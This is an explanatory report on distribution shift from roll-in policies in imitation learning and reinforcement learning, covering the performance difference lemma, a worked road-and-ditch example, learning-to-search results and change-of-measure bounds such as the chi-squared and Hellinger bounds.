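# Distribution shift from roll-in policies: judging a policy on states another policy visited

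## Policies, the states they visit, and roll-in

A policy is a rule that takes the situation a robot, car or program is in and gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. When one decision follows another, a policy's actions also determine which situations come up next. A policy trained or scored on situations that another policy reached may therefore meet a quite different mix of situations when it runs by itself. Researchers in imitation learning and reinforcement learning, the branches of machine learning that deal with sequences of decisions, treat this mismatch as a form of distribution shift. The policy that produced the situations used for training or scoring is the roll-in policy.

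### States, costs and values

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the policy picks an action $a$, the action incurs a cost $c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and the world moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.) A run lasts for a horizon of $H$ steps. $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The goal here is to minimise costs, though much of the literature maximises rewards instead.

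Let $d_\pi^t(s)$ be the probability that the run is in state $s$ at step $t$ when $\pi$ has made all the earlier decisions. This is the state distribution at step $t$, and each step's distribution follows from the one before:

$$d_\pi^{t+1}(s') = \sum_s d_\pi^t(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The policy sits inside the sum. Swap in another policy and the later distributions can all change, even though $P$, the behaviour of the world, stays exactly as it was. Averaging over the steps gives $d_\pi = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} d_\pi^t$, the expected share of a run that $\pi$ spends in each state. With $c_\pi(s)$ for the expected one-step cost of $\pi$'s action in $s$, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define the expected total cost of running $\pi$ as

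$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}[c_\pi(s)] = H\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[c_\pi(s)].$$

Two further functions put a price on being somewhere and on doing something. The value function $V_t^\pi(s)$ is the expected cost from step $t$ to the end of the run, starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_t^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity except that the first action is $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen:

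$$Q_t^\pi(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}^\pi(s'),$$

with $V_{H+1}^\pi = 0$, since nothing remains to pay after the last step. Comparing $Q$ for two actions gives the price of a single decision, on the assumption that $\pi$ handles everything afterwards.

### Experts, learners and roll-in

Imitation learning starts from an expert $\pi^*$, perhaps a human driver or a planning program too slow to use in the field, and trains a learner to act like it. The simplest method is behaviour cloning: record the states the expert visits and the actions it takes there, then fit a policy to those pairs by ordinary supervised learning. In the lecture slides of Kakade and Sun, in *Imitation Learning*, this means choosing, from a given class of policies, the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Ross and colleagues write the general version as

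$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

where $\Pi$ is the class of policies on offer and $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures disagreement with the expert in state $s$ (for instance 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one). Someone who means to use the policy would rather solve

$$\arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

Only the subscript on $d$ differs, but it makes the problem much harder, because $\pi$ is now both the policy being judged and the source of the states. Ross and colleagues point out that we can't compute $d_\pi$ when the system's dynamics are unknown, so we can only sample from it by running $\pi$. The objective also stops being convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), even when $\ell$ is convex in $\pi$ for every state.

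The term "roll-in" comes from learning to search, a family of methods for outputs made of many linked parts, such as a part-of-speech tag for each word of a sentence. *Learning to Search for Dependencies* (2015) describes the procedure. The learner runs a roll-in policy to get a sequence of decisions, keeps everything before some step $t$, and substitutes a different action there. A roll-out policy then finishes the run, and the learner compares the final loss with the original one. The comparison becomes a training example that records how much better or worse one action was than the other in that state. The roll-in policy therefore determines which states appear in the training set, while the roll-out policy affects how good each action appears. Behaviour cloning is the case where the expert does the roll-in and training needs no roll-out, because the training loss compares actions directly.

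With a bad roll-in, a learner can fit its training data perfectly and still learn a poor policy. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) proves this with a seven-state example. From the first state, the expert, called the reference policy, takes action *a*. Action *b* leads to a state the reference never visits, where one continuation is right and the other wrong. If the reference is used for both roll-in and roll-out, *b* looks as good as *a*, because the reference would choose correctly after either. But the procedure never produces a training example at the state after *b*, because it allows only one deviation per run and reaching that state uses it. The learner can therefore choose *b*, match the training data perfectly, and then have to guess, with no data on what to do next. Chang and colleagues attribute the failure to rolling in with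 the reference, which makes the state distribution "unrealistically good".

That result describes a worst case, which doesn't always occur in practice. Welleck, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation*, knew of the result but still rolled in with their expert in every experiment, because this worked best in preliminary trials. Their explanation is that the states an untrained learner visits are mostly noise, and that matching state distributions helps little when the policy class is rich enough to copy the expert almost exactly.

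### Shift from outside and shift from the learner's own actions

Covariate shift is an older statistical term for a mismatch in inputs. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Problem Formulation* defines it as the case where training and test inputs follow different distributions but the rule linking input to output stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. The shift comes from outside the classifier, whose answers don't affect which picture comes next.

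A cloned policy also faces covariate shift, since the expert's action in a given state doesn't depend on which policy reached it, and only the frequency of the states changes. But here the policy's own earlier actions cause the shift. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) attribute the problem to this influence, because supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, and a policy that affects its future inputs breaks that assumption. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) call the result feedback-driven covariate shift and describe two ways it happens. An action can change the next state through the dynamics, as steering changes where the car is. It can also feed back directly, when the policy takes its own previous action as an input. A human driver who is braking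 is usually still braking a moment later, so a learner can do very well on recorded driving by repeating the last action. On the road, a learner that does this will keep braking after it brakes once by mistake.

Algorithms outside imitation learning can also change the distribution of their own inputs. For example, a content recommender does this when its choices drive some of its users away. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call this "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

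The remedy depends on what caused the shift. Cartoons exist before anyone trains a classifier, so an engineer can collect some first and give more weight to the training photographs that most resemble them. A policy's test distribution depends on the policy itself, so an engineer can't sample from it before there is a policy, and revising the policy can change the distribution again. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem.

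Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers define "distributional shift" inconsistently, in terms of trajectories, visited states or datasets. They propose to keep the term for cases where some part of the interaction has changed: the starting states, the observations, the dynamics, the rewards, or the way the system carries out the policy's actions. They would therefore classify a gap between the states in a dataset and the states a learned policy visits as a problem of data coverage, not distributional shift. The older usage is too well established to drop, but their distinction is useful because roll-in can cause a mismatch without any change in the environment.

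### ALVINN

The problem appeared early in self-driving research. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van called the Navlab. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* reports that the original version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, not from a human driver, though ALVINN is often cited as the first network to imitate one. Each image was paired with the steering curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The images showed the road from many positions and angles, so the training data included off-centre views. The network had 45 steering units, ranging from sharp left to sharp right, and on new simulated images it chose a curve within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time. It then drove the real van along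 a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second.

Pomerleau hoped to train later versions of the network on real images while a person drove, but warned that it "must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving" and would also need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake. He carried out this plan in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, which explains the problem. A person who keeps the van in the middle of the road never supplies images of the road from an off-centre position, but the network will sometimes stray there when it drives. In the notation above, the human is the roll-in policy, and $d_{\pi^*}$ gives hardly any weight to misaligned states.

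To train the network on states the human driver had not visited, Pomerleau used software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and to adjust the driver's steering direction for each displacement. Each image became fifteen, covering positions up to 1.75 metres on either side of the van's actual position. After about five minutes of watching a person drive, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed. The paper offers a convincing argument and a working fix, but it gives no figures for the same network without the shifted images, so it doesn't establish how bad the failure would have been.

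### A road and a ditch

The size of the failure is easy to calculate in a toy version of the driving problem. A car starts on a road and drives for $H = 100$ steps. There are two states, road and ditch. The expert never makes a mistake, so it stays on the road and has zero loss. A learner on the road makes a mistake with probability 0.01 at each step, which adds a loss of 1 and puts the car in the ditch at the start of the next step. Every step that starts in the ditch also adds a loss of 1, whatever the driver does, but the right action there returns the car to the road for the following step.

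Suppose two learners behave identically on the road, but in the ditch learner A never takes the recovering action and learner B always does.

We first score the learners on the expert's 100 states, which are all road. Each learner errs with probability 0.01 on the road, so each has an expected $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ error per 100 steps.

Then let them drive. Learner A pays 1 at step $t$ if it has left the road at or before that step, which has probability $1 - 0.99^t$. Summing over the run,

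$$J(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) = 100 - 99\left(1 - 0.99^{100}\right) \approx 100 - 62.8 = 37.2.$$

For learner B, let $p_t$ be the probability of being on the road at the start of step $t$. The car is on the road next time if it was there and made no mistake, or if it was in the ditch, so $p_{t+1} = 0.99\,p_t + (1 - p_t) = 1 - 0.01\,p_t$. Starting from $p_1 = 1$ this gives 0.99, then 0.9901, and there it more or less stays. The expected cost at step $t$ is $0.01\,p_t + (1 - p_t)$, which is 0.01 at the first step, 0.0199 at the second and about 0.0198 at each of the other 98:

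$$J(B) \approx 0.01 + 0.0199 + 98 \times 0.0198 \approx 1.97.$$

| Policy | Expected errors on the expert's 100 states | Expected share of its own steps that begin in the ditch | Expected total cost $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Learner A | 1 | 36.6% | 37.2 |
| Learner B | 1 | 1.0% | 1.97 |

The action-value function shows where the gap comes from. Suppose the car leaves the road at the first step. If the expert drives from then on, the total loss is 2, with 1 for the mistake and 1 for the step spent getting out of the ditch. If learner A drives from then on, the total loss is 100, so the change in roll-out policy makes the loss from the same mistake fifty times as large.

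Collecting more expert driving data would not help tell the learners apart. Even a million recorded steps would include no views of the ditch, where the density ratio of learner to expert is infinite, so A and B would still be tied at one error in a hundred.

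## Whose states decide how well a policy performs

Learners A and B had the same error rate on the expert's states, but when each ran on its own, A's total cost was 37.2 and B's was 1.97. An exact formula accounts for this gap. It breaks the difference in total cost between any two policies into one-step cost differences and specifies which policy's states to average them over.

### The performance difference lemma

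*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved the formula for discounted rewards. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the version for a fixed number of steps and costs between 0 and 1, which fits the notation here.

Take any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The advantage of an action $a$ relative to $\pi'$ is

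$$A_t^{\pi'}(s,a) = Q_t^{\pi'}(s,a) - V_t^{\pi'}(s),$$

the extra cost of taking $a$ at step $t$ and then handing over to $\pi'$, compared with letting $\pi'$ act from step $t$ onwards. Since these are costs, a positive advantage is bad news. Write $A_t^{\pi'}(s,\pi)$ for the average of this quantity over the actions $\pi$ might take in $s$. The performance difference lemma is then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi^t}\left[A_t^{\pi'}(s,\pi)\right].$$

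The proof uses a chain of hybrid policies. Let $\pi_{(t)}$ follow $\pi$ for the first $t$ steps and $\pi'$ for the rest, so that $\pi_{(0)}$ is $\pi'$ and $\pi_{(H)}$ is $\pi$. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left[J(\pi_{(t)}) - J(\pi_{(t-1)})\right],$$

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. (Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping.) Now compare two neighbours in the chain, $\pi_{(t)}$ and $\pi_{(t-1)}$. Both follow $\pi$ up to step $t-1$, so they have paid the same expected cost so far and they reach step $t$ with the same state distribution, $d_\pi^t$. At step $t$ one of them takes $\pi$'s action and the other takes $\pi'$'s. From step $t+1$ both follow $\pi'$. Their expected costs from step $t$ onwards are therefore $Q_t^{\pi'}(s,\pi)$ and $V_t^{\pi'}(s)$, and the difference, averaged over $d_\pi^t$, is the $t$-th term of the lemma.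 Adding up the terms completes the proof.

This holds even if the two policies are not similar. In learning to search, $\pi$ is called the roll-in policy and $\pi'$ the roll-out policy.

The lemma sums advantages rather than counting disagreements with the expert. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a car near the edge of a cliff. A learner that drives straight over the edge makes one bad decision. After that, the expert would also go straight, so the learner agrees with it for the rest of the run. A training method that only counts disagreements may therefore settle on this policy, even if it counts them on the learner's own states. The advantage of the first decision, however, includes the full loss in performance from the fall.

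### Swapping the states

Someone who scores $\pi$ on logged data from $\pi'$ keeps the advantages but averages them over the wrong distribution:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi'}^t}\left[A_t^{\pi'}(s,\pi)\right].$$

Subtracting this from the lemma gives the exact error of a score on borrowed states:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_s \left(d_\pi^t(s) - d_{\pi'}^t(s)\right) A_t^{\pi'}(s,\pi).$$

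A state contributes to the error only if the two policies visit it at different rates and $\pi$'s action there has a non-zero advantage.

In the road-and-ditch example, let $\pi$ be a learner and $\pi'$ the expert. A mistake on the road adds 2 to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, or 1 at the last step, because the run ends before the car has to climb out. The expert's states are all road, so both learners score $99 \times 0.01 \times 2 + 0.01 = 1.99$ on them. This is close to learner B's true 1.97. Learner A's own states also include the ditch, which the 1.99 leaves out and where failing to recover has an advantage of 1 at every step but the last. In the lemma's sum for A, the road states contribute about 1.26 and the ditch states about 35.97, which add up to the true 37.2.

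*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), an influential reinforcement learning paper, deliberately uses the borrowed-state formula. Its method improves a policy in small steps, and at each step it has data only from the old policy. It therefore scores a candidate by its advantages on the old policy's states, "ignoring changes in state visitation density due to changes in the policy". This is reasonable as long as the candidate stays close enough to the old policy to visit much the same states.

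The expert's states can still give the right answer if the learner finishes the run. Exchange $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the lemma, flip the signs, and the result is a mirror form, which Chang and colleagues state alongside the original:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi'}^t}\left[V_t^{\pi}(s) - Q_t^{\pi}(s,\pi')\right].$$

If learner A drives the rest of the way, a mistake at the first step on the road leads to a total cost of 100, while a correct action leads to 36.6. The difference is 63.4, and A makes this mistake with probability 0.01, so the first step contributes 0.634. Adding the contributions from all 100 steps gives 37.2 again.

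| Who produces the states | Who finishes the run | Score of learner A | Score of learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Expert | 37.2 | 1.97 |
| Expert | Expert | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Expert | Learner | 37.2 | 1.97 |

The mistake is to use the expert for both the states and the values that score actions in them. An engineer who has only a log of expert driving has no other option, because both exact versions require running the learner.

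Running the learner from states another policy visited isn't always enough either. The mirror form compares two continuations from each state, but a common objective in reinforcement learning averages the learner's value over states from the policy that collected the data. *Generalized Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson, 2019) shows how this "excursion objective" can choose the wrong policy. Its example uses rewards, so higher is better, and the task never ends. The agent repeatedly reaches a junction where it chooses between an inner and an outer circle. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.6 per step, the first state on the inner circle is worth about 5 and the first on the outer circle about 3.6. The data come from a policy that picks each circle half the time. Averaged over that policy's states, value is highest for a policy that always turns inwards. But in continuous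 use the outer circle yields more reward, because it leads through the most valuable state, which the inward-turning policy never visits. The objective favours the wrong policy because it holds the state frequencies fixed while the policy changes.

Whether that is a fault depends on how the policy will be used. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) points out that the excursion objective assumes the new policy will run as a temporary departure from the current behaviour. The objective may be wrong for a policy that will replace that behaviour permanently.

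### Who rolls in and who rolls out

In learning to search, a designer can choose the roll-in and roll-out policies separately, and Chang and colleagues examine the combinations. Their reference policy may be poor. In a "mixture" roll-out, either the reference or the learner, chosen at random, finishes the run.

| Roll-in | Reference rolls out | Mixture rolls out | Learner rolls out |
|---|---|---|---|
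| Reference | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Learner | Not locally optimal | Good | Reinforcement learning |

"Inconsistent" means that the learner's training regret (its excess cost over the best policy in its class, on the training examples) can shrink to zero per example while its cost in use stays above the reference's by a constant. "Not locally optimal" means that changing a single decision could make the learner much better. In the bottom right corner, the learner gets no help from the reference, so it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which is much harder.

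Chang and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers the top row. In their seven-state example with the reference in both roles, the learner takes action *b*, which the reference wouldn't, and then has to guess. If a wrong guess adds a loss of 1, the learner's average loss is half a unit higher than the reference's. In the lemma's sum, *b* has an advantage of zero, since the reference would finish correctly after it, and the half unit comes entirely from the state after *b*. The reference never visits that state, so the sum over the reference's states is zero.

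Learner roll-outs don't rescue the top row, even though, by the mirror form, they measure the gap exactly when started from the reference's states. Chang and colleagues show this with another seven-state example. The learner's features don't distinguish the two actions in the first state, so it can do no better than pick at random. Learner roll-outs do assign a high cost to the bad branch, but every policy in the class has the same trouble in the first state, so the regret there is zero. Training still produces no example in the later state where the learner makes its avoidable mistake, so it can't correct that mistake.

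Ross and Bagnell nevertheless propose a training method with this pairing, expert roll-in and learner roll-out. They prove that, in the limit, their learner does as well as any policy in its class whose state distribution matches the roll-in distribution. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' result. In their example, every policy in the class takes the wrong branch half the time, so none can match the reference's states, and there is no policy that the learner is guaranteed to do as well as.

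Theorem 2 concerns the roll-out. Suppose the learner does the roll-in, as it should, but a suboptimal reference finishes every run. The losses below are chosen for this report, but they have the same structure as Chang and colleagues' example. The first action is *a* or *b*, and the second is *c* or *d*. The learner can't tell the two second-step states apart, so it has to take the same action in both.

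| First action | Loss if *c* follows | Loss if *d* follows |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0.9 |
| *b* | 1.1 | 0 |

The reference always continues with *c*. Under its roll-outs, *a* leads to a loss of 1 and *b* to a loss of 1.1, so the learner chooses *a*. It then learns that *d* is better than *c* and ends with a loss of 0.9. It has zero training regret and a lower loss than the reference, but changing only its first action to *b* would reduce its loss to zero. The roll-outs don't reveal this because the reference always follows *b* with *c*. When the learner sometimes completes the roll-outs itself, they reveal that *b* can lead to a lower loss.

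An expert that is too good for the learner can also mislead it. Ross and Bagnell describe two roads to a goal, a short one with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the short road without trouble. No policy in the learner's class can stay on that road, though some could manage the long one. Expert roll-outs evaluate each action as if the expert will drive from then on, so the short road looks good, and the learner takes it and eventually falls off.

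Chang and colleagues also tested the combinations. One task was dependency parsing, where the program finds a sentence's grammatical structure by attaching each word to a parent word. The figures are percentages of words that the trained parser attached correctly. The "bad" reference always picks an arbitrary legal action.

| Reference | Roll-in | Reference rolls out | Mixture rolls out | Learner rolls out |
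|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Reference | 87.2 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Optimal | Learner | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Bad | Reference | 68.7 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Bad | Learner | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The choice of roll-in matters a lot when the reference is bad. Under mixture roll-outs, rolling in with the learner instead of the reference raises accuracy from 65.4% to 89.4%. In classifying network intrusions, using a bad reference for both roll-in and roll-out gave an average cost of 1.670, and switching to learner roll-in lowered it to 0.266. The effect is much smaller with an optimal reference. Chang and colleagues conclude that rolling in with the reference is "always bad", which is slightly stronger than their results support. In parsing with an optimal reference and learner roll-outs, reference roll-in scored 88.2 and learner roll-in scored 86.9. In part-of-speech tagging, the choice of roll-in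 hardly mattered (95.58% against 95.61% with reference roll-outs).

Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2017), in *SEARNN*, found similarly mixed results with recurrent neural networks, which produce text one symbol at a time. With learner roll-outs and the better of their two main training losses, moving from reference to learner roll-in cut the error from 1.4% to 1.1% on handwritten words and from 19.5% to 17.7% on spelling correction. Learner roll-in performed poorly on German-to-English translation, so they went back to reference roll-in for that task. They suggest that their reference may not give useful guidance from the bad states an untrained translator reaches, or that learning may be harder from those states.

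### When the roll-in is worse than the learner

The counterexamples so far involve a roll-in policy that is too good. A roll-in policy that is worse than the learner has the opposite effect and makes the learner look worse than it is. For example, a learner C might never leave the road, and make no errors on the states it visits, but not know how to get out of the ditch. Learner A begins 36.6% of its steps in the ditch. If C is scored on A's states, it gets every one of those steps wrong, for an expected 36.6 errors per 100 steps.

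Distribution shift can also harm training, because a learner's early roll-ins come from a poor policy. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert make some decisions during the first rounds of data collection.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) shows that training a learner on the states it visits itself can keep it from ever matching the expert. In one simulation, a robot has to reach a target in a world with two regions, where it responds differently to the same force. The expert always stays in one region, and the learner can represent only a single linear rule, which is enough for that region. The learner converged to the expert's performance when it trained on the expert's states. When it trained on its own states, it kept entering the other region, tried to fit one rule to both, and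 failed to converge.

They also prove a theorem with a very small example. A learner makes three decisions and has only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the start. With probability $\mu \le 1/4$, a left move slips and lands on the right-hand side, where the correct action is right for both remaining steps. "Always left" makes $2\mu$ errors on average and "always right" makes 1, so "always left" is the better policy. The learner picks whichever action is more common in its data.

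Given enough expert demonstrations, the learner settles on left. But suppose it gets only one demonstration before collecting states by itself. If that demonstration slips, its labels are left, right, right, and the learner chooses "always right". Each of its own runs then goes down the right-hand side, where the expert again supplies the labels left, right, right, so the majority stays the same however long training continues. With $\mu = 1/4$, this happens with probability 1/4. The probability falls quickly with more initial demonstrations, and a learner that could choose a different action in each state would avoid the problem altogether. The theorem therefore shows that this failure can happen, without implying that it usually will.

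A learner's own states are the right ones for measuring how well it performs, but they may be too narrow to show what it could gain by changing. The lemma averages over the states of the policy being evaluated, so the gap between an optimal policy and the current one depends on the states the *optimal* policy visits. A policy may therefore have almost nothing to gain in the states it visits now and still be far from optimal, which Kakade and Langford call a "measure mismatch". Their example is a line of 50 states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that picks actions at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until then its data contain no sign that one direction is better than the other.

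### When borrowed states do no harm

The error formula gives zero if the two policies have the same state distribution at every step. This happens when actions don't affect later states, as with a classifier sorting unrelated photographs. It also happens when the learner matches the expert perfectly on every state the expert visits. Such a learner never leaves those states, so any mistakes it would make elsewhere don't affect its performance. Learner C, for example, correctly scores zero on the expert's states. Matching the expert on 99% of those states does not guarantee equal distributions, as learner A showed.

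The error also vanishes if the learner's actions are as good as the expert's in every state, including those the expert never reaches, because then every advantage is zero and the weights don't matter. Laskey and colleagues came close to this case in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. Training on the learner's own states was clearly better with a linear policy, which couldn't represent the expert. Deep decision trees could represent it, and they reached the expert's performance at the same rate whether they were trained on the learner's states or the expert's. It probably helped that 16% of moves went astray at random, so the expert's own runs included some recoveries.

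A weaker condition is enough to show that $\pi$ is no worse than $\pi'$, though not to calculate its exact cost. If $\pi$'s expected advantage relative to $\pi'$ is zero or negative in every state, then by the lemma $\pi$'s total cost is no higher than that of $\pi'$, whichever states $\pi$ visits. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* uses the same fact in terms of rewards, and adds that when values are estimated and policies are approximate, the expected advantage usually has the wrong sign in some states. The comparison then depends on how often $\pi$ visits those states.

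## The change-of-measure argument

If we know how far apart two policies' state distributions are, we can bound the error from scoring one policy on states the other visited, without running the policy being scored. This technique, called a change of measure, rewrites or bounds an average under one distribution using an average under another. It takes one line of algebra and then an inequality. The choice of inequality matters because each rests on a different assumption and can give a very different bound.

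### The density-ratio identity

Write $p$ for $d_\pi$, the state distribution of the policy of interest, and $q$ for that of the roll-in policy. The density ratio is $w(s) = p(s)/q(s)$. For any function $f$ of the state,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] = \sum_s p(s) f(s) = \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\, f(s) = \mathbb{E}_q[w f].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $q(s)$, so $q(s)$ must be positive wherever $p(s)f(s)$ is not zero. If $f = c_\pi$, the expected one-step cost of $\pi$'s action, then multiplying the expectation by $H$ gives the total cost $J(\pi)$.

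Learner A from the road-and-ditch example slips off the road with probability 0.01 per step and never gets out of the ditch. Suppose the logged data come from a better driver, who slips with probability 0.001 per step but also never gets out. A's share of steps on the road is 0.634, as before. The better driver's share is $\frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.999^{t-1} = 0.952$.

| State | Learner A's share, $p$ | Logged driver's share, $q$ | Ratio, $w$ | A's expected cost per step, $f$ |
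|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.634 | 0.952 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Ditch | 0.366 | 0.0479 | 7.64 | 1 |

A's expected cost on the logged driver's states is $100 \times (0.952 \times 0.01 + 0.0479 \times 1) = 5.74$, less than a sixth of the true 37.2. Weighting each state by its ratio recovers the true value: $100 \times (0.952 \times 0.666 \times 0.01 + 0.0479 \times 7.64 \times 1) = 37.2$.

This calculation uses A's cost in each state, which an engineer can find by checking what A would do there. If the log contains only the costs of the driver's own actions, the ratio has to cover actions as well as states. Slipping on the road then gets a ratio of $0.666 \times 0.01/0.001 = 6.66$, because A is on the road 0.666 times as often as the driver but is ten times as likely to slip there.

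If the logged driver never slips, $q$ is zero in the ditch and the identity fails. The weighted average then covers only road states and equals 0.63, so it omits the 36.6 that A incurs in the ditch.

### Four bounds

If we know the ratio for every state, the identity gives the exact answer. The bounds are useful when we know less, perhaps only an upper limit on the ratio or some overall distance between the two distributions.

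Suppose that $f$ is never negative and that no state has a ratio above some number $C$. Replacing every $w(s)$ with $C$ can only raise the weighted average, so

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] \le C\, \mathbb{E}_q[f].$$

This is the supremum bound. In the example $C = 7.64$, so A's cost is at most $7.64 \times 5.74 = 43.9$. The bound requires $f$ to be nonnegative, but advantages can be negative. A function that equals $-0.05$ on the road and 1 in the ditch averages 0.0003 on the driver's states and 0.33 on A's, an increase by far more than a factor of 7.64. For such a function, the bound applies to the absolute value.

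Spencer and colleagues apply the supremum bound to imitation learning, with the expert as the roll-in policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The learner errs at most $C$ times as often on its own states, and each error adds at most $u$ by the performance difference lemma. Its total cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most $H C u \varepsilon$. They also give a bound of $H^2\varepsilon$, which does not depend on $C$, and use the smaller of the two.

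One lopsided state can ruin the supremum bound even if the learner hardly ever goes there. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the averages of the squares, is more forgiving:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] = \mathbb{E}_q[wf] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q[f^2]}.$$

This bound assumes only that both second moments are finite. The second moment of the ratio is one more than the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)$, a standard measure of how far $p$ is from $q$. It also equals $\mathbb{E}_p[w]$, the average ratio over the states $\pi$ visits. Here that average is 3.22, and the bound on A's cost is $100 \times \sqrt{3.22 \times 0.0480} = 39.3$. Suppose there were also a pothole that the learner hits once in ten thousand steps and the driver once in ten million. Its ratio of 1,000 would make the supremum bound useless but add only 0.1 to the second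 moment.

*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) derives the version for sets of states, $p(S) \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\,\sqrt{q(S)}$. Because the bound scales with the square root of $q(S)$, cutting the errors on the roll-in states by a factor of a hundred lowers the bound on the learner's errors only by a factor of ten. Controlling the $r$-th moment of the ratio for some $r > 2$ raises the exponent on $q(S)$ from $1/2$ to $1 - 1/r$, and the result approaches the supremum bound as $r$ grows.

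Both of these bounds multiply. A third adds, and doesn't use the ratio at all. If $f$ lies between 0 and $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \mathbb{E}_q[f] = \sum_s (p(s) - q(s)) f(s) \le R \sum_{s:\,p(s) > q(s)} (p(s) - q(s)) = R\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between $p$ and $q$. The inequality assigns the maximum cost to every visit the learner makes to a state beyond the roll-in policy's visits, and subtracts nothing for states the learner visits less often. A is in the ditch for an extra 0.318 of its run, so the bound is $5.74 + 31.8 = 37.6$. The bound is nearly tight because A incurs the maximum cost on each of those extra steps.

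*On the Stability of Spherical Hellinger-Kantorovich Flows* (2026) states the same bound for functions between $-M$ and $M$, where the factor is $2M$. It then applies Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log w$ under $p$. This helps when only KL has been measured, but it loosens the limit on A's cost to 55.1.

### The Hellinger lemma

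The fourth bound both multiplies and adds. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities:

$$D_H^2(p,q) = \sum_s \left(\sqrt{p(s)} - \sqrt{q(s)}\right)^2.$$

For any function $h$ between 0 and $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[h] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_q[h] + 2R\,D_H^2(p,q).$$

To prove the bound, we write $\sqrt{p} = \sqrt{q} + (\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q})$ and square both sides. Since $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$, this gives $p \le 2q + 2(\sqrt p - \sqrt q)^2$ in every state. We then multiply by $h$, sum over states, and replace $h$ with $R$ in the last term. In the example, $D_H^2 = 0.181$ and the bound is 47.7.

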